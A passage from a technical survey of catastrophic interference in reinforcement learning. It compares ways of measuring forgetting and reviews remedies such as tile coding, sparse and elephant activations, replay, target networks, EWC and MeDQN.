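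| Drop in the policy's true value | Two hidden layers, 128 to 512 units each | Little effect |

The first result is from Ghiassian and colleagues, who predicted values in Mountain Car under a fixed policy. They also varied the network's depth from one to four layers and found little effect. The second is from Bengio and colleagues, whose agents uncovered parts of an image and then classified it. When they trained ordinary image classifiers of the same design, the larger ones had more interference. The third and fourth are from Liu and colleagues' 2023 and 2020 studies.

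Differences in the range of network sizes tested might explain the disagreement, but they do not account for all the results well. Ghiassian and colleagues' largest network was only slightly wider than the smallest in the 2023 study, so interference could fall up to some width and rise after that. However, Bengio and colleagues' largest networks had over six million weights, compared with about 270,000 in the largest of the 2023 study, and they still had less interference than smaller ones. The two studies by Liu and colleagues both included Cartpole and widths of 128 to 512, but only the later one found a clear effect.

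The type of learning problem does not explain the conflict either. Ghiassian and colleagues studied prediction, where the policy is fixed, but Bengio and colleagues found the same result in control, with agents that were learning to act using a version of DQN.

A better explanation is that the change in TD error depends on the step size, while the gradient measures leave it out. Ghiassian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best learning curve, whereas the 2023 study trained every network using the Adam optimizer with a step size of 0.0003, whatever the network's width. Adam moves each weight by roughly the step size, even if its gradient is small. A last hidden layer of 512 units has eight times as many output weights as one of 64, so the same step size moves the estimate about eight times as far if the units' outputs are similar in size and the weight changes all push the estimate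 in the same direction.

Both findings could therefore be correct. Suppose that widening a network halves the inner product of the gradients at A and B but makes each step four times as large. The update at B then moves v(A) twice as far. If v(A) was exactly right before the update, its squared error rises four times as much, even though the gradients have become less alike.

This explanation remains untested, because none of these studies reported both kinds of measure for the same range of widths. A direct test would be to train networks of 5 to 512 units, once with a common step size and once with a step size tuned for each width, and compute every measure on the same saved weights. If the explanation is right, tuning the step size should shrink or remove the increase that Liu and colleagues found in 2023.

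### Which optimizer forgets least?

Ashley and colleagues compared four optimizers: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, RMSProp, and Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp's scaling. They used two image-classification tasks and two value-prediction tasks, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which the agent followed a fixed policy. For each optimizer and task, they chose the step size with the best learning performance and then made 500 runs. The table shows some of their rankings, where 1 means the least forgetting.

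| Optimizer | Digits, retention | Digits, relearning | Mountain Car, overlap | Mountain Car, loss change | Acrobot, overlap | Acrobot, loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Tied 3 | 4 | 4 | Tied 1 | 3 | Tied 3 |
| Momentum | Tied 3 | 3 | 1 | Tied 1 | 4 | 1 |
| RMSProp | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Tied 3 |
| Plain gradient descent | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

How the optimizers rank depends heavily on the measure. In Mountain Car, Adam is last by activation overlap but tied for first by pairwise loss change. In the second image task, which uses pictures of clothing, retention was below 0.001 with every optimizer, so retention could not distinguish them, but their relearning scores still differed.

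Ashley and colleagues advise measuring both retention and relearning where possible, and at least pairwise loss change in reinforcement learning. They found that activation overlap often disagreed with the other measures and advise against relying on it alone. They also recommend plain gradient descent over Adam when forgetting is likely, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the image tasks. Pairwise loss change gives it little support in value prediction, where plain gradient descent ranks last in Mountain Car, behind Adam, and only slightly ahead of Adam in Acrobot.

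Low measured interference also did not correspond to accurate predictions. In Mountain Car, the four optimizers had similar errors. In Acrobot, RMSProp was clearly the most accurate, but it tied for worst on pairwise loss change. One possible reason is the choice of test states. Interference was measured on an even grid of positions and velocities in Mountain Car and on random points in the state space in Acrobot, whereas accuracy was averaged over states the policy visited. An update can disturb estimates for states the agent never reaches without making its predictions worse in practice.

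These experiments used small networks and fixed policies. Ashley and colleagues describe the measurement of forgetting in control problems as an open question.

### Forgetting as inconsistency

All the measures based on error need some standard of accuracy, such as a reward, a TD target or a true value. The 2025 definition by Sanati and colleagues does not, because it compares a learner's predictions before and after training on data drawn from those same predictions. Let q be the learner's predictive distribution, which gives the probability it assigns to each possible future observation and output. Let q*ₖ be the average prediction of many copies of the learner, each trained for k updates on data drawn from q. The learner's propensity to forget is the difference between the two distributions:

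Γₖ = D(q, q*ₖ)

D is a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. The aim is to distinguish lost information from justified changes of belief and from changes in performance.

To apply this to the two-state example, we treat each prediction as a normal distribution centered on the estimate, with a variance of 1. In a simulated update at B, the target is 8 plus random noise, so with α = 0.5, v(A) moves by 0.4 times that noise. Averaged over many simulations, the prediction for A is still centered on 10, but its variance grows from 1 to 1.16, so the prediction for A becomes slightly less certain even though the learner has gained no new information.

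Γ does not depend on the real reward at B, even though the real update ruins the estimate for A if that reward is 0 and changes nothing if it is 8. This is because Γ describes the learner's general tendency to lose information, not the damage from a particular experience. Γ also takes a lot of computation to measure, because each measurement requires many simulated training runs.

Sanati and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which tracks the probability of every possible setting of its weights, has a Γ of zero. In the two-state example without noise, this learner would conclude from A's reward that the first weight must be 10. It would then use B's reward to set only the second weight, leaving v(A) at 10, which shows that a learner can change its weights without forgetting.

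However, a low Γ is not always desirable, because a learner that ignores all new data also scores zero. In a regression experiment that varied momentum and network size, training was most efficient at an intermediate level of forgetting. Γ is therefore more useful for studying how a learner behaves than for choosing the best learner.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

In 2020, Liu and colleagues pointed out that interference is always relative to a performance objective, an update rule and the samples used in the update. Two methods should therefore be compared on the same test. In the most controlled test, both methods process the same recorded stream of transitions from a fixed policy, in the same order. Both should start with equally accurate estimates, because otherwise the more accurate method has more accuracy to lose.

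The test states and their weights should also be the same, and the experimenter should choose them before training begins. They should include states that the stream has not visited for a long time, and the experimenter should report results for these separately from results for recently visited states, so that gains in one group cannot cancel losses in the other. Where a simulator is available, true returns are a better standard than TD errors, because TD errors change with each method's own targets.

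Using the same step size for both methods is not necessarily fair. In the two-state example, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the first increase in squared error at A from 10.24 to about 0.10, but the agent also learns a tenth as much about B. To avoid favoring a method that hardly learns, an experimenter can tune each method equally thoroughly, report results over a range of step sizes, and compare interference for a given amount of new learning.

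The agents being compared should also have the same memory and computation. An agent that trains on 64 stored transitions per step has a large advantage over one that uses each transition once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of another difference, such as network design.

When an agent learns from a recorded stream, its choices don't affect the data it sees. A second experiment should therefore let each agent choose its own actions, while the experimenter still tests it on the same fixed states. If a method does better only in this second experiment, its advantage may come from exploring better rather than forgetting less.

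## Can a network be built so that an update stays local?

In the two-state example, learning about B did not damage the estimate for A when the two states had orthogonal features. Several research groups have tried to give neural networks the same property by changing the inputs or the hidden units so that the gradients at unrelated states are nearly orthogonal.

The price is that the agent has to learn about more states separately. Suppose each of D dimensions runs from 0 to 1, an update affects only the states in a cell of width ℓ, and the agent needs n visits to learn the value of one cell. If it visits all cells equally often, it needs

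visits = n/ℓᴰ

With n = 10 and ℓ = 1/4, that is 160 visits in two dimensions and 2,560 in four. Halving ℓ confines any damage to a smaller region but raises the totals to 640 and 40,960.

### Tile coding, alone and as input to a network

Coarse coding represents a state by the regions that contain it, out of many overlapping regions. The code is sparse if only a few regions contain each state. Tile coding is the version with rectangular regions. James Albus introduced it in the 1970s, and Richard Sutton's 1996 paper on sparse coarse coding showed that Sarsa with tile coding could learn control tasks such as Acrobot.

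Tiling each dimension separately avoids the exponential growth in the number of tiles. Ten dimensions with four tiles each then need 40 tiles per tiling instead of about a million. But if the value is still a sum of tile weights, updates are no longer local. In Mountain Car, for example, all states with the same position share a tile whatever their velocity, so an update to one state also changes the values of the others. The function can also represent only a sum of separate effects, one for each dimension. If extra speed saves 50 steps at one position according to the function, it must save 50 steps at every other position too.

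Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction by feeding the tiles to a neural network. For example, a ReLU with a weight of 1 on one position tile, a weight of 1 on one velocity tile and a bias of −1 has a positive output only when both tiles are active, so it responds to a single small cell. In Mountain Car, tiling the dimensions separately made a linear function's final predictions worse but hardly affected a network's.

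The kernel formula also shows why tiled inputs help. Its second part contains the factor A·B + 1, and with tiled inputs A·B is the number of tiles the two states share. With eight tilings, the factor is 9 for a state paired with itself and 1 for two states with no tile in common. Tiling shrinks this part of the inner product for such states but does not remove it. Hidden units that respond to both states also still contribute to the first part.

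For the prediction task, the researchers gave each network about 400 weights, enough for 135 hidden units with raw inputs or 5 with tiled inputs. The network with tiled inputs learned quickly and became accurate. The network with raw inputs also became accurate but learned slowly, while a linear function of the tiles learned quickly but was less accurate. The researchers then ran Sarsa without replay on the control version of the task. The network with raw inputs failed to solve it even with 800 hidden units, and the network with tiled inputs learned fastest.

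They also tested a method that adds only one input. It projects each observation x onto a sphere of radius r in a space with one extra dimension:

f(x) = r(x, 1)/‖(x, 1)‖

The plane that bounds a ReLU's active region can cut off a small cap of the sphere, so the unit can respond to only a small region of the original space. This method gave the most accurate predictions in Mountain Car and also solved the control task.

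In their higher-dimensional test, a robot learned to predict collisions from 150 camera values, which became 9,600 inputs with tiling and 300 with the projection. Both methods worked, but so did a network with raw inputs, so this test is less informative. Local features are not always enough, since networks failed in some experiments even when each input feature responded only near a chosen point.

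### Five learning systems with three kinds of input

In their 2020 study, Ghiassian and colleagues asked whether such inputs also help networks that already use the standard aids. They compared raw observations with two alternatives:

- **Binned inputs** divide each dimension separately, into 20 bins in Mountain Car and 32 in Acrobot. The input for the bin that contains the observation is 1, and the others are 0.
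- **Tile-coded inputs** cover all the dimensions together. In Mountain Car, eight tilings of 4 × 4 tiles gave 128 inputs. In Acrobot, eight tilings of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 would give 2,048, so the researchers used hashing to squeeze them into 512, which makes some unrelated tiles share an input.

They combined each kind of input with five learning systems: plain gradient descent and Adam, each with and without replay, and Adam with both replay and a target network. The tasks were predicting values in Mountain Car under a fixed policy and learning to act in Mountain Car and Acrobot. Each network had one hidden layer, with 50 units for Mountain Car and 100 for Acrobot, and the replay buffer held 2,000 transitions. They ran every setting 30 times.

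Tile-coded inputs improved on raw ones across the learning systems. Binned inputs sped up learning in most cases, with the same or better final performance. Neither made performance worse in any comparison. Both widened the range of step sizes that worked well, which is useful for an agent that learns from a single stream and can't rerun its experience to tune the step size.

The researchers measured interference only in the prediction task, using the gradient cosine. Both kinds of input lowered the cosine in almost all cases. With raw inputs, Adam, replay and a target network together also gave a lower cosine than plain gradient descent.

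This does not establish that less interference caused the faster learning. The tile-coded network for Mountain Car had 6,400 weights on its inputs, compared with 100 for the network with raw inputs, and tiles also make it easier to represent the sharp breaks in the value function. The extra weights alone are unlikely to explain the faster learning, because the 2018 study found a similar benefit in prediction with equal numbers of weights. It is harder to rule out that tiles helped by making the sharp breaks easier to represent. The tasks had only two and four dimensions, and the researchers say it is unclear how well the approach would work with many more.

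### Training a network to have sparse features

Tiles are fixed before learning begins. Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained networks to have sparse features, so that few hidden units were active for any one state. (This differs from sparse weight initialization, which removes connections at the start.) They added a penalty for each hidden unit whose average output m over a batch of data exceeded a target β:

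penalty = log(m/β) + β/m − 1

With β = 0.1, a unit whose average output is 0.2 adds about 0.19 to the loss, while a unit whose average is 0.1 or less adds nothing. An earlier form of the penalty also applied to averages below β, and it made the features less sparse in several tasks.

They first trained each network on a large batch of transitions from a policy that explored much of the state space, then froze the hidden layers. A Sarsa agent then learned to act by updating only the output weights, without replay. On Mountain Car, Acrobot, Puddle World (a navigation task) and Catcher (a simple game), the sparse features worked about as well as tile coding. An ordinary network with the same two hidden layers did poorly on all four and learned nothing in Catcher. Penalizing large weights or randomly switching off units during training did not give consistent results, so the benefit did not come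 from regularization in general.

In Puddle World, the researchers chose five widely separated states and counted how many of the 256 units were active for both states in each pair. The average was 8.8 in the sparse network and 54.0 in the ordinary one. During training, the ordinary network's estimates for all five states tended to fall together, which would be expected if updates at some states were lowering the values of others. The sparse network's estimates approached the true values.

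Freezing the hidden layers isolates the effect of sparse features, because the learner becomes linear and the second part of the kernel disappears. It also avoids the harder problem of learning features from a stream. The agent benefited from a large, varied batch of data that a purely streaming agent would not have.

More sparsity did not always help. Two other penalties left only 2 to 3 percent of units active in Catcher, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why those networks did poorly there. But similar sparsity worked in Puddle World, so the right amount seems to depend on the task.

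### Gating hidden units by location

Lo and Ghiassian (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Online Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Self-Organizing Maps*, tried to get local updates without a pretraining phase. A self-organizing map is a set of reference points that spread out over the inputs a system receives. For each observation, the nearest point moves toward it and pulls its neighbors on the map along. Their version gives each hidden unit one reference point and multiplies the unit's output by

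exp(−distance from the observation to the reference point/κ)

At a distance of κ from its reference point, the unit's output falls to 37 percent of what it would otherwise be, and at 3κ to 5 percent. The same factor multiplies the gradients of the weights below the unit. Both parts of the kernel therefore become small unless some unit's reference point is close to both states.

The agents learned from each transition once, without replay or a target network. In Mountain Car, the gated network learned faster and performed better than a network with replay, a target network and adaptive step sizes. In Lunar Lander, it learned faster than that network and performed about as well. The gated network had no more weights than the others. The results are averages over 30 runs.

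They also computed an overlap score, which is zero if two states have no active units in common. In Mountain Car, the gated network scored 0.11. Plain Sarsa without replay scored 0.17, about the same as the network with replay, a target network and adaptive step sizes, but did much worse at the task. The score alone therefore does not explain the differences in performance.

This method measures similarity by distance between observations, so it does not separate two cars with similar observations on opposite sides of a break in the value function. For images, distances between raw pixels would be an even poorer guide. The reference points also keep moving, which changes value estimates in a way that the kernel formula does not capture.

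### Fuzzy tiling activations

Tiling can also happen inside the network. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (Pan, Banman and White, 2019) divided the range of each hidden unit's weighted sum into bins and gave each bin its own output. If the range is 0 to 1 and there are four bins, a sum of 0.3 gives the outputs (0, 1, 0, 0). But these outputs don't change when the sum moves within a bin, so their slope is zero and gradient descent cannot train the layer below.

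The fuzzy version also activates nearby bins. Any other bin outputs 1 − x if its nearest edge is a distance x from the sum and x is less than a constant η, and zero otherwise. With η = 0.25, a sum of 0.3 gives (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0), and a small change in the sum now changes the outputs of the neighboring bins. If each bin has width δ, at most 2⌊η/δ⌋ + 3 of a unit's outputs can be nonzero, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. When η equals δ, the limit is five, however many bins there are. This sparsity does not depend on training.

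Each bin covers a strip between two parallel planes in the layer's input space, rather than a half-space. Two distant states can fall into the same strip for one unit, but they are unlikely to do so for many units.

The researchers first used a regression task to isolate the effect of correlated data. The inputs drifted slowly or quickly, but their long-run distribution stayed the same. On a correlation scale from 0 to 1, the errors of ReLU networks began to rise above 0.5, while networks with fuzzy tiling got only slightly worse, and only above 0.9.

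They then used the activation in DQN's last hidden layer, with 64 units and 20 bins per unit. The modified DQN learned better than ordinary DQN in Mountain Car, Cartpole and Acrobot, and it did better without a target network than with one. Ordinary DQN generally did poorly without a target network, and giving it an equally large last layer did not produce the same gains. All of these agents used a buffer of up to 100,000 transitions, so the control experiments did not test streaming learning.

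Lunar Lander was the exception, and it shows that performance can suffer when features overlap too much or too little. Pan and colleagues had set the range to −20 to 20 in every task. In Lunar Lander, many sums fell into the same few bins, so the features overlapped too much. Performance was much better with a range of −1 to 1 or −0.1 to 0.1. With −0.01 to 0.01, overlap was low but performance was poor again. Pan and colleagues suggest that there was too little generalization. They also mention that the layer below may have stopped learning, because sums outside such a narrow range have zero gradient.

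### Elephant activation functions

To keep both parts of the kernel small, Lan and colleagues designed a unit whose output and slope are both close to zero for most inputs. They named it the elephant activation function because of its shape and the saying that elephants never forget:

Elephant(z) = h/(1 + |z/a|ᵈ)

The curve is a bell centered on z = 0. Its height is h, its width depends on a, and a larger d makes its sides steeper. With d = 4, the output is half of h at z = a, about 6 percent of h at 2a and 1 percent at 3a. The slope is zero at the center, largest on the sides and close to zero farther out.

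Suppose a hidden unit's weighted sum is 0.1 at state B and 0.8 at state A. The table compares three kinds of unit, using h = 1, a = 0.2 and d = 4 for the elephant unit. The last two columns give the unit's contribution to k(A, B) divided by its contribution to k(B, B), leaving out the factor that depends on the raw inputs.

| Unit | Outputs at B and A | Slopes at B and A | First part | Second part |
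|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.10, 0.80 | 1, 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.10, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.56 | 6.7 | 0.56 |
| Elephant | 0.94, 0.004 | −2.2, −0.02 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

With ReLU or tanh, this unit strongly links the two states through both its output and its slope. The elephant function makes both links less than 1 percent as strong as the unit's effect at B.

Lan and colleagues prove that k(A, B) is exactly zero for a network with one hidden layer if d is infinitely large and every hidden unit's weighted sum differs by more than 2a between the two states. This condition is strict, because it fails if even one unit responds similarly to both states. The method could fail if a is too large, because distant states would share active units, or too small, because hardly any units would respond to a given state. The researchers spread out the units' starting constants so that different units would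 respond to different inputs. In most experiments, they also normalized the inputs to the units and let h and a change during training.

They first tested the function on a stream of 200 points from a sine curve, in order from left to right. They showed the network each point once, updated it ten times on that point, and stored no data. Afterward, its mean squared error over the whole curve was 0.008, compared with 0.41 for the best network trained with the sparsity penalty and 0.47 for a ReLU network. Predicting zero everywhere would give 0.5, so the ReLU network had retained almost nothing useful about the curve as a whole.

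In a related test, the researchers changed the target at one point of a curve each network had already learned. The elephant network's output changed mainly near that point, while the ReLU network's output changed across the whole curve. Local change was correct here because the other targets stayed the same. If the whole curve had shifted, the elephant network would have needed new data from every part of it.

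For reinforcement learning, they ran DQN on Mountain Car, Acrobot, Catcher and Pixelcopter, with replay buffers ranging from 10,000 transitions down to 32. They tuned the step size for each setup, used networks with similar numbers of weights, and averaged the results over ten runs. As the buffer shrank, agents with other activation functions did much worse, but those with elephant functions still did well in all four tasks. Even the smallest buffer held a full minibatch, so an agent could use each transition in several updates. None of these experiments tested an agent without a buffer.

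The results with large buffers were less consistent. With a buffer of a million transitions, DQN's average score was higher with elephant functions than with ReLU in eight of ten Atari games. For Rainbow, it was higher in only five, though the gain in *Phoenix* was large (26,033 against 6,442). A buffer of that size already protects against much forgetting, so some of the gains may have other causes. With SAC on simulated robots, elephant functions performed about as well as ReLU in most tasks.

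DQN scored lower with fuzzy tiling than with ReLU in eight of the ten Atari games. But Lan and colleagues used a range of −20 to 20, which Pan and colleagues had found unsuitable for Lunar Lander, so the comparison may understate how well fuzzy tiling can perform. Elephant functions also need tuning. Their best width was about 0.1 in *Battlezone* and about 1.2 in *Qbert*, and Lan and colleagues offer no principled way to choose it.

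### Moving generalization to another part of the system

If a network with local updates generalizes poorly, a separate component could provide the generalization. Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning*, built a Q-learning agent with a memory that is not designed to generalize. A fixed random projection of the input selects a small set of memory cells, and the value estimate is the sum of the numbers stored in them. An update changes only those numbers.

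The agent plays a mouse that meets objects in a garden and must decide whether to approach, eat, hide or run. It can query a frozen language model about an object's properties, such as whether it has four legs or smells tasty. The answers are similar for different birds of prey, so the agent can respond sensibly to an eagle after learning only about hawks.

After training the memory agent on most of the objects, the researchers trained it only on two new poisonous plants. On average, it kept its performance on the original objects, while an agent with an ordinary two-layer network lost much of its own. The memory agent also learned from single transitions without replay, though the researchers report only one such run.

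The language model cannot forget during this experiment because its weights never change. It also generated the rewards, so it was well suited to answering questions about them. The design therefore depends on a general model that already describes the world in useful terms. The experiment does not show how an agent could learn such a model from its own stream of experience.

### Broad updates that are correct elsewhere

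All of these methods try to reduce the effect of an update on distant states. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that broad effects can be useful if the network represents its task well. A unified factored representation encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They suggest that networks forget partly because their representations lack these properties.

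Their simplest example is the function y = |x|. A network can compute it by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x), then multiplying the sum by one weight that sets the slope. If the target slope changes, training that weight on only positive values of x also corrects the outputs for negative x. The gradients at x = 1 and x = −1 have a large inner product, but the errors have the same sign, so the update is helpful under the sign rule.

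The researchers built such a network by hand and compared it with networks that had learned the function by gradient descent. They trained each one only on positive x, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back for 20 cycles, then measured its error on the original function at negative x. The hand-built network forgot much less, but only if the slope changed in small stages. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the changed slope with a sawtooth wave, which did not fit the network's symmetry.

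Networks that generate images showed a similar pattern. Networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, forgot less than networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. Adding spare hidden units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more. Training ordinary networks to imitate the Picbreeder networks' internal representations reduced forgetting in three of four tasks, which suggests that the representation matters, not just the unusual architecture.

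A lookup table would also pass the test with |x|, because training on positive x would never change its entries for negative x. But while the slope is 0.25, the table would still contain the old values for negative x, whereas the factored network could have learned the new ones without training on negative x. The forgetting score counts only errors on the original function, so it does not measure this advantage.

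Something similar could happen in value learning. If the reward for each step in Mountain Car changed from −1 to −2, all the values under a fixed policy would double, and a network with one weight for the overall scale could learn this from a small region. But Lehman and Stanley's experiments involved no value learning. Their networks fit curves and images to targets that the researchers supplied, and in the successful cases the change matched a regularity already in the network. An agent that bootstraps from changing estimates has no guarantee that its next target will match one.

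## How well do replay, target networks and retention objectives protect old values?

An agent can also protect old values without making its updates local. Replay and target networks, both standard in DQN, do this by changing the training data and the targets, respectively. Other methods add a term to the training objective that directly discourages forgetting.

### What replay restores

Replay counters long runs of similar updates by training again on states the agent has left and by averaging the gradients from several states, so that opposing changes partly cancel before the weights change.

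In the two-state example, suppose the buffer holds A and B in equal numbers and each update averages their two gradients, with α = 0.5. Starting from the weights (10, 0), v(A) falls at first, because B has a large error and A has none. It drops to about 7.1, then recovers as the error at A grows and A's gradient raises v(A) again. After 50 updates, v(A) is 9.7 and v(B) is 0.3, whereas training on B alone left v(A) at 3.6. Replay does not reduce the overlap between the two gradients, so here it repairs the damage to v(A) rather than preventing it.

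A buffer usually drops its oldest transition when a new one arrives. If the agent trains on a batch of 32 after every step, it uses each transition in about 32 updates before the buffer drops it, whatever the buffer's size. A larger buffer spreads those uses over a longer time, which protects old values for longer but delays the use of new data. With a million transitions in the buffer, the agent first samples a new one after about 31,000 steps on average, compared with about 310 steps with 10,000 transitions.

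A large buffer does not guarantee stable values either. The agents that reached plateaus in Fedus and colleagues' Atari experiments already used replay and target networks. In *Catastrophic Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave DQN a buffer of 50,000 transitions on two versions of Cartpole. DQN learned quickly on both, and then its performance collapsed.

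### When the old data run out

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) tracked how well agents retained a skill as its data left the replay buffer. The agents learned to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. The first had perpendicular spaces, the next two had diagonal spaces at 25 and 50 degrees, and the last had parallel spaces. These are separate tasks, but old data can also leave the buffer within one task when an agent stops visiting a region of the state space.

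PPO discards its data after each round of training, and its success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply after the first switch. SAC, which had a buffer of a million transitions, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. Perpendicular parking made up half of SAC's buffer at step 1 million, a quarter at step 1.25 million, and none at step 1.5 million. SAC therefore began to forget while its buffer still held 250,000 transitions from perpendicular parking, so a buffer may need to hold a substantial share of old data.

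When the researchers reversed the order of the layouts, SAC again kept earlier skills for longer than PPO. A third agent, Drama, learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO agent inside it. Drama forgot after each switch, much as PPO did. Nolle and colleagues suggest that even if the model carries over to a new layout, the policy trained in it still applies only to the current layout.

The buffer is a plausible explanation for SAC's advantage, but the researchers did not vary its size, and SAC differs from PPO in other ways. They did rule out a lack of capacity, because when the layout changed at random between episodes, all three agents reached about the same success rates as when they learned each layout alone. The study measured only success at parking, so it does not show what happened to the value estimates.

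PPO could not simply borrow SAC's buffer. It needs data from its current policy, and stored transitions come from older ones.

### What a target network protects

In the example with states A, B and C, an update at B lowered v(A) from 10 to 6.8, and the next update, at C, lowered v(C) from 10 to 8.4. If the agent instead takes its bootstrapped values from a copy of the network made before the update at B, A still has a value of 10 in the copy, so the TD error at C is zero and v(C) stays correct. But the current estimate for A still falls to 6.8, because the copy doesn't stop updates at B from changing the shared weights.

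The effect on v(C) depends on whether the agent corrects v(A) before it refreshes the copy. If it does not return to A, the new copy gives A a value of 6.8, and the next visit to C does the same damage as before. If it visits A twice before the refresh, v(A) recovers to 9.2, and the next visit to C lowers v(C) only to 9.6. A target network therefore gives the agent time to correct old values, but only new visits or replay can correct them.

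Target networks also delay useful changes. With one-step targets, information about a reward moves back at most one state per refresh, unless generalization carries it further. If the agent refreshes the target network every 1,000 steps, a reward takes about 20,000 steps to affect the target for a state 20 steps earlier. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives this delay as a reason to do without target networks.

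In Liu and colleagues' comparisons, target networks usually reduced interference, but not always.

### Preparing for the next few updates

An ordinary update lowers the error on the current batch, whatever it does to later learning. In their 2023 study, Liu and colleagues propose an "online-aware" objective, which favors weights that will still give low errors after several more updates:

J(w) = average of L(Uⁿ(w); D) over samples D

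Here D is a sample of past transitions, Uⁿ(w) is the set of weights after n ordinary updates on batches from D, and L is the average squared TD error on D. J is high when learning from one batch would worsen the estimates for the rest of the sample, and low when it would improve them, so minimizing J encourages helpful generalization as well as discouraging interference.

Minimizing J exactly means differentiating through all n updates, which takes a lot of computation. Reptile, an existing method from research on learning to learn, avoids this:

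1. From the current weights w, take n ordinary steps on successive batches, ending at wₙ.
2. Return to w and move only a fraction β of the way to wₙ, so that w ← w + β(wₙ − w).

The case n = 2 shows why this can help. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients for two batches, and treat the targets as fixed. With a step size of α, the average movement over the two possible orders is

w₂ − w ≈ −α(g₁ + g₂) + ½α²∇(g₁·g₂)

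The first term is ordinary learning. The second moves the weights toward values where the two gradients are better aligned, so that a step on one batch also helps the other. Ordinary training also has this second term, but it is tiny when α is small. Reptile can take larger steps in the first stage and then use β to keep the overall movement small, which makes the second term larger relative to the first.

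Liu and colleagues compared the Reptile version with three alternatives on Acrobot and Cartpole, using Deep Q-iteration without a target network. The first was the unmodified algorithm with batches of 64 transitions, the second used batches 10 to 40 times larger, and the third added a term that directly rewarded gradient alignment. Every agent had a buffer of 10,000 transitions. They tuned each method and averaged its results over 30 runs.

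The online-aware agents had much less interference and degradation than the others and earned more reward. Directly rewarding gradient alignment helped far less, possibly because the product g₁·g₂ also grows when the gradients get longer. The large batches generally did poorly and in two cases increased interference, so processing more data per update does not explain the online-aware agents' gain.

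The extra gradient steps might explain part of the difference between the agents. The online-aware agents took 5, 10 or 20 small steps before each change to their weights, while the agent with a large batch took one. The comparison has no baseline that takes the same small steps and keeps the whole result.

Adding the online-aware objective to agents with target networks helped noticeably in Cartpole but only slightly in Acrobot, where those agents already learned reasonably well without it. A scaled-up baseline, apparently the one with large batches, did even better in Acrobot but worse than the unmodified algorithm in Cartpole. The online-aware agents were the most consistent across the two tasks.

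If the buffer no longer holds any transitions from a region, forgetting the values there does not raise the objective J, so J cannot protect them.

### Holding weights in place

A simpler way to retain old learning is to penalize changes to the weights that it depends on. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds this penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The wᵢ* are the weights at the end of an earlier task, and Fᵢ estimates how much that task depends on weight i. In the two-state example, A's value depends only on the first weight, so a strong penalty would preserve it by holding that weight at 10 while the agent learns B's value with the second.

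EWC worked much less well in the parking study. Nolle and colleagues added it to PPO and measured backward transfer, the average change in success on each earlier layout from the end of training on that layout to the end of the experiment. Backward transfer was −0.904 without EWC and −0.764 with the best settings, so the agent still lost most of what it had learned. Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10 left backward transfer about the same (−0.813 and −0.820) but halved the small benefit that earlier layouts gave to later ones.

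EWC also records the weights and their importance when a task ends, so it requires task boundaries, which an agent learning a single task from a stream doesn't have.

### Holding outputs in place

A penalty on outputs lets the weights change freely as long as the value estimates stay close to their earlier values. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation*, used DQN's target network as the source of the old outputs. Their method, MeDQN, minimizes

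DQN loss + λ × average of Σ (Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a))²

where Q̂ is the target network, the sum is over all actions, and the average is over a separate set of states. The researchers raised λ during training, from 0.01 to between 1 and 4, because an agent has little worth preserving at first. In Mountain Car, a small fixed λ gave fast early learning that later became unstable, and a large one gave slower but steadier learning.

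The target network supplies the values for the old states, so the method does not need to store their rewards or next states. One version, MeDQN(U), records the lowest and highest value seen for each input and draws random states from within those limits instead of storing old states. Its buffer held only 32 transitions, or one batch, and it trained on each batch up to four times.

With a buffer of 32 transitions, MeDQN(U) did better than DQN with 10,000 in Mountain Car, Acrobot, Catcher and Pixelcopter. DQN with a buffer of 32 did much worse than either. In Mountain Car, the researchers also tracked which action each agent preferred in one randomly chosen state. DQN with the small buffer kept losing and relearning the best action, while MeDQN(U) consistently preferred it. Tracking the preferred action shows forgetting more directly than a score does, but this test covered only one state.

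Random states are a poor substitute for real ones when the inputs are images, because few combinations of pixels resemble anything in the game. MeDQN(U) fell well behind in the MinAtar versions of *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. A second version, MeDQN(R), therefore draws real states from a larger buffer. These are its final scores in *Seaquest*, averaged over ten runs:

| Buffer size | DQN | MeDQN(R) without the penalty | MeDQN(R) |
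|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 25.8 |
| 10,000 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 27.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 |

The middle column shows that most of the gain came from the penalty rather than the changed training schedule. But at 1,000 transitions the penalty added only about 1 point, close to the margin of error, as expected if it can protect only states still in the buffer. MeDQN(R) scored higher than DQN at every buffer size, and Lan and colleagues describe it as more robust to buffer size. But when the buffer shrank from 10,000 to 1,000, its score fell by 38 percent, compared with 30 percent for DQN.

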